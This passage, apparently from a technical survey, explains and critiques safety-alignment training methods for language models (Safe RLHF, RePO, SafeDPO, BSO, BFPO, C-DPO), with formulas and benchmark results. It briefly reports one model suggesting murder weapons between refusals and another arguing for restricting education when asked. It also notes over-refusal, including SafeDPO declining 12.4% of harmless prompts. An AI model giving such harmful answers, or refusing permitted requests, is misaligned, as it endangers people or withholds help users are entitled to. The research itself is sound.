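Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing as λ rises. The penalty for leaving the reference model is split in two, with half subtracted from the reward and half added to the cost. After the division, this penalty has a weight of β/2 and r − λc has a weight of 1/(1 + λ), so the penalty's weight relative to r − λc is β(1 + λ)/2. This equals β when λ is 1 and 3β when λ is 5, so raising λ to penalise harm more also keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The textbook expected-cost solution keeps β fixed, so the two approaches can produce different policies at the same λ.

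The loss also includes a term that rewards the policy for reproducing example answers, so that it doesn't lose general ability. Developers normally use pretraining text for this, but Dai and colleagues did not have LLaMA's pretraining text, so they used the Alpaca instruction data. Each new round uses the previous round's model as the reference, so the policy can end up much further from Alpaca-7B than a single round would allow.

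### Updating the multiplier

After a policy update, Safe RLHF compares the average cost of recent responses with the limit C and changes λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − C)

The learning rate α controls the size of the change, and updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The average cost is a moving average over recent batches because single batches are noisy.

In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was 0. If the average cost stayed 2 above the limit, λ would rise to 1.02 after one update and to about 2 after 25. If it stayed 2 below the limit, λ would take about 50 updates to fall to 0.5. The rule therefore raises the penalty on harm faster than it lowers it. For the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues tightened the limit to −3 and raised α to 0.04.

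To test whether adjusting the weight on cost, λ, during training helped, the Safe RLHF paper also trained models with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged those models less helpful and less harmless than the Safe RLHF model. In theory, the right fixed λ leads to the same optimal policy as an adjusted one. The seven weights were widely spaced, so a value between them might work well, but the experiment shows that guessing one is risky.

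### Memory, cost and instability

During reinforcement learning, Safe RLHF keeps six models in memory:

| Model | Trained at this stage? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Generates responses |
| Reference model | No | Anchors the KL penalty |
| Reward model | No | Scores helpfulness |
| Cost model | No | Scores harm |
| Reward critic | Yes | Estimates reward from unfinished text |
| Cost critic | Yes | Estimates cost from unfinished text |

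Du and colleagues count three trained models: the reward model, the cost model and the final policy. They leave out the critics, which also take up memory. A model in training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen one needs about 2. If all six models have 7 billion parameters, they need roughly 380 GB, before any working memory for the text. Plain DPO, with one trained model and one frozen, needs about 126 GB.

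Text generation and annotation also add to the cost of training, because the policy has to produce new responses token by token throughout and annotation starts again in every round. Dai and colleagues list the substantial financial cost as a limitation.

Liu and colleagues call this training unstable as well as expensive. One reason is that the critics estimate results for a policy that keeps changing, while each change in λ alters the policy's objective. The moving average also makes λ respond late. By the time the average falls below the limit, λ may have been too high for many steps, and the model may already have become much more cautious than required. When Liu and colleagues tested Beaver-v1 on BeaverTails prompts, its average cost was −11.64, far below its training limit of 0. Their prompts differed from the training prompts, so the gap isn't a clean measure of overshoot.

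Errors in the scoring models are another problem, because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, including those that score well only because the cost model is wrong about them. The KL penalty limits this search. Retraining the cost model on new responses can correct some of the errors, but people must label those responses first.

### Why sampling from the current policy helps

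The main advantage of constrained RLHF is that training can respond to the mistakes the model currently makes. A fixed preference dataset contains the mistakes of the model that generated it, but safety training can lead the model to make different ones.

When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused, then suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, then refused again. Dai and colleagues regard such half-refusals as an intermediate stage in training a model to be both helpful and harmless. A dataset made only from Alpaca-7B's answers might contain few of them. Beaver-v2 had a subtler weakness: it rejected the idea that restricting education was beneficial when asked directly, but could argue for it when told to explain the advantages. The researchers searched for such failures before the second and third rounds and added 464 and 636 of the resulting prompts, respectively,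 to the training mix.

Within a round, PPO keeps generating responses and the cost model scores them. If a type of harmful answer becomes more common, it can be penalised at once, provided the cost model scores it as harmful. Between rounds, people label new responses to train the cost model further. Harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe can therefore become more common until the next round of annotation, so fresh sampling is much less useful when the cost model is poor.

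Samples from the current policy also make the λ update possible, because their average cost shows whether the policy meets its limit. The average cost of a fixed dataset can't show this because it doesn't change as the policy improves.

### The Beaver results

On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The last column below shows the share of comparisons that Beaver-v3 would be expected to win against Alpaca-7B, given each difference in Elo scores.

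| Criterion | Judge | Elo gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Humans | 364 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | Humans | 238 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |

Dai and colleagues scored the responses with reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. Alpaca-7B's responses were split almost evenly between costs above and below zero. The first round lowered costs overall, and the second further reduced the number of responses above zero. In the third, rewards rose while most responses stayed harmless. They attribute this last shift to the constraint, since a model that already meets its cost limit has more room to improve helpfulness.

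These results show that the complete procedure worked on a weak 7B model in 2023. They don't show how much each part contributed, because every round added new prompts, new labels and more training as well as another run of constrained PPO. A tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase went into the evaluation set, so some test attacks resembled those used in training. Many evaluation prompts were about safety, which makes the helpfulness scores a poor guide to over-refusal on everyday requests.

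One comparison partly separates the effect of the method from the effect of more data. Dai and colleagues took the responses from the first round, collected a single overall preference for each pair and ran ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved clearly, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This result supports separating the two goals, but the methods differ in both annotation and training objective, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

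### Later constrained-RLHF algorithms

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) addresses "safety compensation", its term for safe answers offsetting harmful ones. Its method, RePO, replaces each cost c with max(c, 0), so safe answers count as zero. In the paper's example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5. Their ordinary average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but their rectified average is 2.5, which exceeds it.

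Each RePO update trains the policy on the reward alone for safe responses and on (r − λc)/(1 + λ), as in Safe RLHF, for unsafe ones. Making an already safe response more cautious therefore does not raise its score, which removes one incentive for needless refusals.

Peng and colleagues prove that optimising with the rectified cost and an adjustable λ is equivalent to solving the hard-constrained problem. In practice, λ is always finite, so some probability of harm remains. With rectified costs, the harmful answer to the earlier three-answer prompt has a probability of 4.6% at λ = 2 and 0.09% at λ = 4. Since the rectified average cannot fall below zero, lowering λ never improves the dual objective, and a developer has to decide when λ is high enough.

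In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with an ordinary expected-cost constraint did not make it safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They also report better results than strong baselines on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The training curves count a response as unsafe when the cost model scores it above zero, so they show that RePO optimises its target better. Any mistakes in the cost model also affect these counts.

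Safe RLHF also estimates its average cost from a sample, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. A high-confidence constraint requires enough evidence that the true average is below the limit. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 17, about what Liu and colleagues measured for their best model. With 1,000 independent responses and a limit of 0, the measured average would have to be below about −0.9 to give 95% confidence. This protects against an unlucky sample, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones in the average, and the result still depends on the cost model's accuracy.

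*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces Safe RLHF's changing λ with a fixed penalty. This removes one source of instability, but the size of the penalty then matters a great deal, as the runs with fixed weights showed. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the constrained approach to models that handle images as well as text.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats use of the model as a continuing series of interactions instead of a single answer, and does not require fitting a reward model. Its two algorithms provably converge to the best constrained policy, whereas Safe RLHF had only experimental support. The number of training steps and human comparisons the algorithms need grows only polynomially as the required accuracy increases.

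Some methods that learn without a reward model estimate the direction of improvement by running slightly altered copies of the policy and asking people to compare the results. These copies may be unsafe even when the main policy is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. This requirement matters most when a model learns from live users. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, hired annotators see the harmful samples before the model is released, and these samples make up much of the cost model's training data.

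## Training in one stage from safe and unsafe labels

SafeDPO, the method of Kim and colleagues, replaces the scoring models, critics and repeated sampling of Safe RLHF with ordinary preference training on a fixed dataset. It uses the helpfulness mark and the safety labels h, but not the "safer" mark. Before training starts, a short script edits the pairs according to their labels:

| More helpful response | Other response | Action | Margin |
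|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep | 0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep | Δ |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap winner and loser | Δ |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop | – |

The loss is then the DPO loss with one extra term:

L_SafeDPO = −E[ log σ( u − (h_l − h_w)Δ ) ]

Here w and l mark the winner and loser after any swap, and u is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The factor h_l − h_w is 1 on a mixed pair and 0 on a pair of safe responses. With Δ = 0, the method is plain DPO on the edited data.

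In the serial-killer example, the refusal A replaces the detailed answer B as the winner. As calculated earlier, u is then −0.3, so the loss is 0.85 without a margin and 10.3 with a margin of Δ = 10.

Kim and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B for three epochs with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. A cost model classified 96.9% of the trained model's test responses as safe, compared with 45.5% for the SFT model it started from. Five human annotators, who judged two responses to each of 100 test questions, rated 94.3% of the trained model's responses safe, compared with 43% for the SFT model. They rated only 49.9% helpful, compared with 86.8% for the SFT model. Part of that drop comes from the instructions, which told annotators to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, and a safe redirection as unhelpful.

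### From the hard constraint to the recipe

The derivation starts from the hard-constrained optimum, in which every unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity. Call this edited reward r_c. Solving the optimum for r_c gives the same expression as in DPO, β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The DPO loss would therefore find the right policy if annotators had chosen between responses according to r_c. They chose by helpfulness instead, but the safety labels are enough to work out what they would have chosen under r_c:

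- If both responses are safe, r_c equals the ordinary reward, so the recorded choice stands.
- If one response is safe, its finite reward competes with minus infinity. The Bradley–Terry model gives it a 100% chance of winning, so the safe response must be the winner.
- If both are unsafe, Kim and colleagues argue that the pair has no weight in the preference distribution that r_c defines, and they drop it.

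The derivation also relies on the earlier feasibility assumption that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ on every prompt. In a May 2025 preprint, Kim and colleagues justified a similar assumption by noting that a reply such as "I cannot answer that" is generally safe. A language model gives every such reply some positive probability, so the assumption is easy to meet in theory.

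To avoid working with infinite rewards, the proof subtracts a finite penalty K from the reward of each unsafe response and then lets K grow. The optimal policy's total probability of an unsafe response is at most ε once

K ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards span 10 points, β is 0.1 and safe responses have a probability of 1% under the reference model, a penalty of 11.2 limits unsafe responses to one in a thousand. If safe responses have a probability of only one in a billion, the required penalty rises to just 12.8. The proof therefore tolerates reference models that are almost always unsafe. Training is less forgiving, because the loss compares only the responses that appear in the dataset, and a model cannot learn to prefer a safe answer that nobody recorded.

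### How the margin changes training

The margin changes the size of each update and leaves its direction alone. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(Δ − u) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))

so a training step raises the winner relative to the loser with a strength proportional to σ(Δ − u). In a mixed pair, the weight depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap u | Δ = 0 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 50 |
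|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

Without a margin, a pair has almost no effect on training once u reaches 5. With Δ = 10, it still has nearly its full effect at u = 5, and the effect fades only around u = 10. When β is 0.1, u = 5 means that the log-probabilities of the two responses have moved apart by 50, or about half a unit per token for a 100-token response. That is already an enormous change in their odds. The extra training may still help because users will rarely elicit the recorded harmful answer word for word, and training longer against it may also make other wordings less likely. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

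Kim and colleagues tried margins (Δ) of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Even with no margin, the harmless ratio was comparable to that of Safe RLHF, which scored 89% on the same test, and it remained high at every other setting. At Δ = 50, helpfulness deteriorated. The last column of the table suggests that this happened because the weight is fixed at 1, so training no longer distinguishes the pairs the model has learned from those it still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues had already seen text degenerate when they removed DPO's weighting. Kim and colleagues recommend a margin between 0 and 10.

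A margin also makes labelling errors more harmful. If an annotator wrongly marks one response in a safe pair as unsafe, SafeDPO treats the pair as mixed and trains the model against a good answer. With Δ = 10, it does so for far longer than plain DPO would.

### Where the proofs hold

Kim and colleagues prove that the loss has the same set of optimal solutions for every Δ. On a mixed pair, however, the loss is −log σ(u − Δ), which keeps falling as u rises and never reaches a minimum. At Δ = 10, for example, it is 0.69 when u is 10 and 0.00005 when u is 20. Because the winner's probability cannot exceed 1, u can grow without limit only if the unsafe response's probability goes to zero. The margin makes no difference in that limit, so the proposition is correct. But no language model reaches the limit, and the margin does matter at any point where training stops, which is the reason for adding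 it. The proposition therefore does not guarantee that two trained models with different margins will behave alike.

The result also depends on the safe response winning every time. Suppose it wins in only 90% of otherwise identical cases, because of labelling errors or pairs too similar for the network to distinguish. The best gap is then finite and increases with the margin. It equals Δ + log(0.9/0.1), which is 2.2 without a margin and 12.2 with Δ = 10.

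Kim and colleagues also state that their guarantees still hold when another convex loss replaces DPO's, and they name identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a candidate for future work. But IPO's squared loss, (u − 1)², keeps the gap from growing without bound, as *Suan* (2026) notes, and this breaks the guarantee. With a margin Δ, the loss on a mixed pair becomes (u − Δ − 1)², which is smallest at u = 1 + Δ. The unsafe response therefore keeps a positive probability, and changing Δ changes the optimal policy.

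The argument for dropping pairs of unsafe responses is weaker than the argument for swapping. Such pairs occur in the data because some model wrote both responses. Comparing them under r_c requires subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined. With a finite penalty K, the two penalties cancel and the recorded helpfulness preference remains. The rule in the 2025 preprint is consistent with this, since it kept these pairs in their original order. The hard constraint doesn't require dropping them, but doing so is sensible because it avoids teaching the model which of two harmful answers is more useful.

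If both responses in every recorded pair for a prompt are unsafe, dropping those pairs leaves the model with no training signal on that prompt. It then has to generalise from other prompts, even though the original model may have been weakest on the dropped ones. By GPT-4o-mini's ratings, described earlier, SafeDPO would discard 82% of one set of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. A developer could recover the lost prompts by writing a safe response to each and pairing it with the harmful ones, which would turn every dropped pair into two mixed pairs. If all the added responses were refusals, this might also teach the model to refuse too readily.

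### Which part of the recipe matters most

Kim and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for SafeDPO's results. The first was that removing pairs with an unsafe winner is enough, which they tested with the filtered run described earlier (DPO-SAFEBETTER). The second was that the margin alone is enough, so they added it to three versions of DPO without the swap. The table gives harmless ratios according to the same cost model, and helpfulness on the same scale as before (SFT = 0, DPO on helpfulness = 10).

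| Training | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Helpfulness at Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% | 9.18 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 8.82 |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | – | – | – | 97.2% | 4.86 |

The most informative comparison is between SafeDPO and DPO-SAFEBETTER with Δ = 10, which use the same margin and both train on safe pairs and on mixed pairs with a safe winner. SafeDPO adds only the swapped pairs, in which the harmful answer was more helpful than the safe one, and its harmless ratio is 35 points higher. Training on these pairs counteracts the model's tendency to give a fuller answer regardless of harm. SafeDPO also takes more training steps because it has more data, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. On 798 test prompts, with both methods at their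 main settings, SafeDPO gave a safe response on 377 prompts where DPO-SAFEBETTER gave an unsafe one, and the reverse happened on one prompt.

The swapped pairs also account for much of the lost helpfulness. Adding them to the training data lowers the score from 8.82 to 4.86. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because the reward model rewards informative answers to harmful requests. In a separate test, SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of harmless prompts, so some useful answers were lost too.

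Kim and colleagues conclude that the margin brings modest gains and is not a solution by itself. That fits the first two rows better than the third. Adding Δ = 10 to DPO-HARMLESS raised the harmless ratio by 17 points, to within 3.4 points of SafeDPO, and more than tripled helpfulness. The margin helps more there because the "safer" mark should already put the safe response first in every mixed pair, so the margin always favours the safe response. In helpfulness data, the unsafe response is sometimes preferred, and the margin then only weakens the update. The experiments show that the direction of the mixed pairs matters most, but the margin adds a good deal once the direction is correct.

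SafeDPO's average cost over three training runs with different random seeds was −6.2, with a standard error of 0.13, so its safety was stable in this set-up. SafeDPO was much less dependable in the experiments of Hounie and colleagues described earlier.

### Models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters

Kim and colleagues also applied SafeDPO to five models without changing the hyperparameters. They measured harmlessness as the negative of the average cost, so higher values are safer.

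| Model | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 4.40 | 96.4% | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 4.43 | 95.5% | 6.07 |
| Alpaca on Llama 2, 7B | 4.86 | 97.2% | 5.92 |
| Alpaca on Llama 3, 8B | 4.29 | 97.9% | 6.44 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 7.60 | 97.0% | 5.57 |

The harmless ratio varied by no more than 2.4 points across the five models, so the recipe didn't need separate tuning for each one. We can learn little from the table about the effect of size, because the models come from different families. Kim and colleagues say that SafeDPO also improved helpfulness across these models, but they report no scores for the starting models at the other four sizes. The 13B model's high helpfulness may come mostly from its starting model. Kim and colleagues trained and tested all five models on the same benchmark, and they didn't have enough memory to try larger ones.

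Another group tested SafeDPO on different models as a baseline for a competing method, and the results were less uniform (*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026). On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, SafeDPO scored 86.5% for safety on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 90.9% against GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request. On a second model, it scored only 46.7% against GCG. A model can therefore avoid nearly all unsafe answers on prompts like those in its training set and still be easy to attack.

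### Bregman Safety Optimization and the source of the margin

SafeDPO adds its margin because a wider gap seems useful, and only afterwards shows that it leaves the optimum alone. *BSO*, a paper of May 2026, derives the margin from the objective instead. It gives each unsafe response a finite penalty K (the paper writes C) and maximises r(x,y) − K · h(x,y) with the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. In the optimal policy, the gap between two responses is

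u* = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − K(h_w − h_l)

Moving the last term to the other side gives the difference in helpfulness as u* + K(h_w − h_l). The Bradley–Terry model turns this difference into the probability of the recorded choice, and maximising that probability gives the loss

−E[ log σ( u + K(h_w − h_l) ) ]

When the winner is safe and the loser is unsafe, the expression inside the logistic function is u − K, as in SafeDPO with Δ = K. The margin is therefore the number of reward points that an unsafe response loses. With a margin of 10, harm outweighs any helpfulness advantage of less than 10 points.

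Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) then generalises the loss. In the data, the odds against the winner are R_data = P(y_l beats y_w)/P(y_w beats y_l). The model's version of these odds is R_θ = exp(−u − K(h_w − h_l)). When the two agree on every pair, the policy is optimal for the penalised reward. BSO measures their disagreement with a Bregman divergence, which takes a convex function φ and computes how far it lies above its own tangent:

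D = φ(R_data) − φ(R_θ) − φ′(R_θ)(R_data − R_θ)

The divergence is zero only when the odds are equal. R_data is unknown for individual pairs, but the paper proves that minimising the average of φ′(R_θ)R_θ − φ(R_θ) − φ′(1/R_θ) over the recorded choices has the same effect as minimising the divergence. Computing this average requires only the policy, the reference model and the labels. One choice of φ gives the logistic loss above, and other choices weight the pairs differently.

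### Penalising unsafe winners and swapping them

*BSO* describes its logistic loss as exactly the SafeDPO objective. The formula is the same, but SafeDPO applies it after swapping and dropping pairs, while the derivation in *BSO* uses the original helpfulness choices. If the unsafe response is the winner in those original choices, the loss is −log σ(u + K), whose gradient weight is σ(−u − K). With K = 10 and u = 0, the weight is 0.00005. A large penalty therefore leaves such a pair with almost no effect on training, and the tiny update still favours the unsafe response. Swapping the same pair with Δ = 10 produces an update in the opposite direction with a weight of almost 1.

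The two objectives also have different optima. Suppose that 70% of annotators find the unsafe response in a mixed pair more helpful, and let v be the gap in favour of the safe response. Averaged over all annotators, the unswapped loss is lowest at v = K + log(0.3/0.7), or 9.15 when K is 10. Swapping always labels the safe response as preferred, so the best v is infinite for any margin. The two objectives agree only as K goes to infinity.

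With β = 0.1, a gap of 9.15 would make the unsafe response extremely rare, so the finite optimum is not a serious weakness. However, it is hard to reach because most datasets record only one choice per pair, and in this example 70% of those choices would contribute almost nothing.

The ablations by Kim and colleagues happen to test this. Their DPO on helpfulness with an added margin uses the unswapped logistic loss, with K equal to Δ. With Δ set to 10, it produced a harmless ratio of 51.6%, against 97.2% for SafeDPO. Removing the pairs with unsafe winners raised the ratio to 62.1%, and restoring those with a safe loser, with their labels swapped, raised it to the 97.2% of SafeDPO. On this benchmark, the objective that *BSO* derives and the one that SafeDPO uses give very different results.

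The practical version of BSO swaps and drops pairs. The paper explains that a very large K would make training numerically unstable, and that editing the data orders the responses as a large K would. The practical version also keeps a moderate K in the loss, and with the logistic φ it is SafeDPO. The original derivation no longer explains the margin, because the penalty now enters twice, in the swap and in the loss. The proof that BSO finds the optimal policy doesn't carry over either, because after swapping, R_data is zero on every mixed pair, and R_θ can match it only with an infinite gap.

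### BSO's experiments

BSO's default φ differs from the logistic one mainly in how heavily it weights mixed pairs. The logistic weight can't exceed 1, while the default weight, (R_θ^(1+λ) + R_θ^(−λ))/4, has no upper limit for mixed pairs. Here λ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight grows, not the multiplier for a cost constraint. For a safe pair at the start of training, the default weight is 0.5, the same as in DPO.

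The paper trains Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and compares BSO with SFT, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. When scored with the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and harmless ratio on both models, with a larger advantage on Qwen. DeepSeek-V4, a language model used as a judge, also ranked BSO first on both measures for Llama. A run took about 20 minutes for Qwen and 45 for Llama on a single H200 processor, so other groups could check the results with little compute.

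Good performance depended on a narrow range of settings. Of eight values of the penalty K from 5 to 50 tested on Qwen, 30 was best, and harmlessness fell from 40 upwards. Even at K = 30, BSO was only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO. Of six values of λ from 0 to 1, 0.2 was best, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed at 0.6 and above. The paper says that BSO needs one hyperparameter beyond DPO, but in this version both K and λ matter. The paper also tuned them on the same measures it uses to compare the methods, reports no repeated runs and describes no similar search for SafeDPO's margin. BSO's advantage over SafeDPO may partly reflect more careful tuning.

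With the published settings of K = 30 and λ = 0.2, a mixed pair has R_θ = e^30 at the start of training, when u is 0. Its weight is then about 10^15, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe responses. The training code limits the overall size of each update, but this does not restore the balance between pairs. If the code follows the formula, one mixed pair determines the direction of the update for its whole batch until u comes close to 30, and most batches of 16 would contain such a pair. Safe pairs, which teach the model which acceptable answer is more helpful, would then have almost no influence for much of the run. That makes the reported gain in helpfulness hard to explain from the loss alone, and an independent replication would be more useful than another variant of φ.

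### Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization and finite targets

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) avoids infinite gaps by giving every pair a specific target. Its method, BFPO, ranks safe and helpful responses first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful responses with little useful detail, and finally harmful responses that are thorough.

BFPO always subtracts the implicit reward of the less helpful response, b, from that of the more helpful one, a. Call this gap u_ab. In terms of the safety label h, its target is

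g = 1.5(1 − h_a) − 0.5(1 − h_b) − α

and the loss is the average of (u_ab − g)²/β². The constant α shifts all four targets:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target, α = 0 | Target, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 | −1 |

A negative target means that the less helpful response should gain. With α = 0.5, the setting in the experiments, BFPO reverses mixed pairs with an unsafe winner, as SafeDPO does. It also uses the pairs that SafeDPO drops. When both responses are harmful, it lowers the more helpful one relative to the other, which gives the model some guidance on prompts with no safe response in the data. (The paper says at one point that α is useful when negative, but with this formula a negative α would favour the more helpful of two harmful answers.)

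BFPO's small targets require large changes in log-probability because β is also small. With β = 0.01, a target of 1 is met when the log-probabilities of the two responses have moved apart by 100. SafeDPO with β = 0.1 reaches the same separation at u = 10, where its default margin has cut the gradient weight to half. Beyond that separation, BFPO would pull the log-probabilities back together, whereas SafeDPO keeps pushing them apart with decreasing strength.

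Zhang, Torr and colleagues illustrate the method with four possible answers, ordered from most to least helpful, of which the first and third are safe. DPO and IPO trained on helpfulness reproduce that order. BFPO learns the intended order of first, third, fourth, second, but its preference for safety can be weak. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and β is 1, as in their example, the loss is lowest when the safe answers have probabilities of 41% and 32% and the unsafe ones 15% and 12%, so unsafe answers still make up 27% of the total. Reducing β to 0.1 cuts their share below 0.01%.

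In theory, with α = 0, BFPO matches RLHF with a single combined reward

(p_safe + E_safe)(p_help + 0.5)

where p_safe is the probability that people would judge the response safe, E_safe is the average of p_safe over the policy's responses to the prompt, and p_help is the chance that the response beats another on helpfulness. This reward is bounded, so BFPO sets a strong preference for safety and not a hard constraint. The equivalence takes both responses from the policy in training, while the experiments use public datasets. It is also exact only if safety and helpfulness are unrelated among the responses to a prompt, because it multiplies their averages. On dangerous prompts the two are often related, since the fuller answer tends to be the harmful one.

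### BFPO's results

Zhang, Torr and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 general helpfulness pairs, which they treated as safe, and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each training step used equal numbers of pairs from the two sources. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following, and safety with a separate classifier applied to the model's responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful text.

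| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both datasets | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both datasets | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.2% |
| BFPO, α = 0 | 12.76 | 92.9% |
| BFPO, α = 0, unbalanced batches | 15.59 | 88.8% |

BFPO was nearly as safe as DPO trained only on safety data, and about three times as helpful. The labelling function explains less of this than the comparison with DPO suggests. Replacing DPO's loss with IPO's, which has a finite target, raised the share of harmless responses by 50 points on the same data mixture, without special labels. BFPO without the shift and the balanced batches was slightly less safe than IPO, though more helpful. Balancing the batches then raised safety by 4 points, and adding the shift raised it by another 2. The finite target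 and controlled data mixture seem to matter at least as much for safety as the labelling function's four-way ranking.

The paper also compares BFPO with the Beaver model from Safe RLHF and with Llama 2's chat model, and reports that BFPO achieves similar or better safety after a single round of training. Those models use different base models and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the method's effect.

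A second experiment started from Zephyr-7B, a chat model already trained with DPO. Zhang, Torr and colleagues had it answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice, used a classifier to find the harmful responses and ranked the answers for helpfulness with another model. This left 1,500 prompts and needed no human annotation. BFPO raised the share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8% and the helpfulness score from 10.99 to 14.41. On the same data, DPO reached 74.4% harmless responses and IPO reached 72.8%. The experiment suggests that a small set of a model's own failures can make it considerably safer. However, the same classifier labelled the training responses and judged the test responses, so the model trained with BFPO may have learned some of the classifier's biases along with the difference between safe and harmful answers.

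## Setting a price on harm and relabelling the data

SafeDPO and BFPO rely on a yes-or-no safety label, which doesn't show how severe a harm is. A numerical cost does, and it lets a developer keep plain DPO training and change only the preference labels. The developer scores each recorded response by r − λc, where r is its reward and c its cost, labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and runs DPO on the result. With the right multiplier λ, the optimal policy for r − λc is also the best policy under an expected-cost limit (see the section on constraints). Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they find λ.

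### How the price changes a label

For the serial-killer question, a reward model might give the detailed answer B a reward of 5 and the refusal A a reward of 0, while a cost model might give B a cost of 9 and A a cost of −6.

| λ | Score of refusal A | Score of detailed answer B | Winner | Bradley–Terry chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | B | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | B | 12% |
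| 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | A | 73% |
| 1 | 6 | −4 | A | 99.995% |

The winner changes from B to A when λ exceeds B's extra reward divided by its extra cost, which here is 5/15, or about 0.33. Below that value, B wins even though its cost is well above zero. SafeDPO would make A the winner regardless of the rewards, because only A is safe.

Each pair has its own switching price, which makes it hard for one λ to suit all of them:

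| Pair | More helpful response | Other response | Winner changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | r = 5, c = 9 | r = 0, c = −6 | λ = 0.33 |
| Both unsafe | r = 6, c = 12 | r = 2, c = 4 | λ = 0.50 |
| Both safe | r = 3, c = −2 | r = −3, c = −12 | λ = 0.60 |

At λ = 0.4, the refusal wins the mixed pair, but the more harmful answer still wins the unsafe pair. Raising λ to 1 makes the less harmful answer win the unsafe pair, but it also makes a very cautious reply beat a useful one that was already safe. SafeDPO would drop the unsafe pair and leave the safe pair unchanged. Replacing each cost c with max(c, 0), as Peng and colleagues do in reinforcement learning, would also let the useful answer win the safe pair.

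A value of λ is meaningful only relative to the two scoring models. If a developer doubled every cost score, λ would have to be halved to produce the same labels. A λ that worked in one project is therefore a poor default for another.

### Constrained DPO, one round at a time

Liu and colleagues call their method Constrained DPO (C-DPO). They took 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails and scored every response once, using public reward and cost models already trained on the whole dataset. Each round then has four steps:

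1. Compute r − λc from the stored scores and mark the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner.
2. Run DPO on the new labels, with the SFT model as the reference.
3. Sample four responses from the trained model to each of 1,000 training prompts, and average their costs.
4. Add 0.04 × (average cost − C) to λ.

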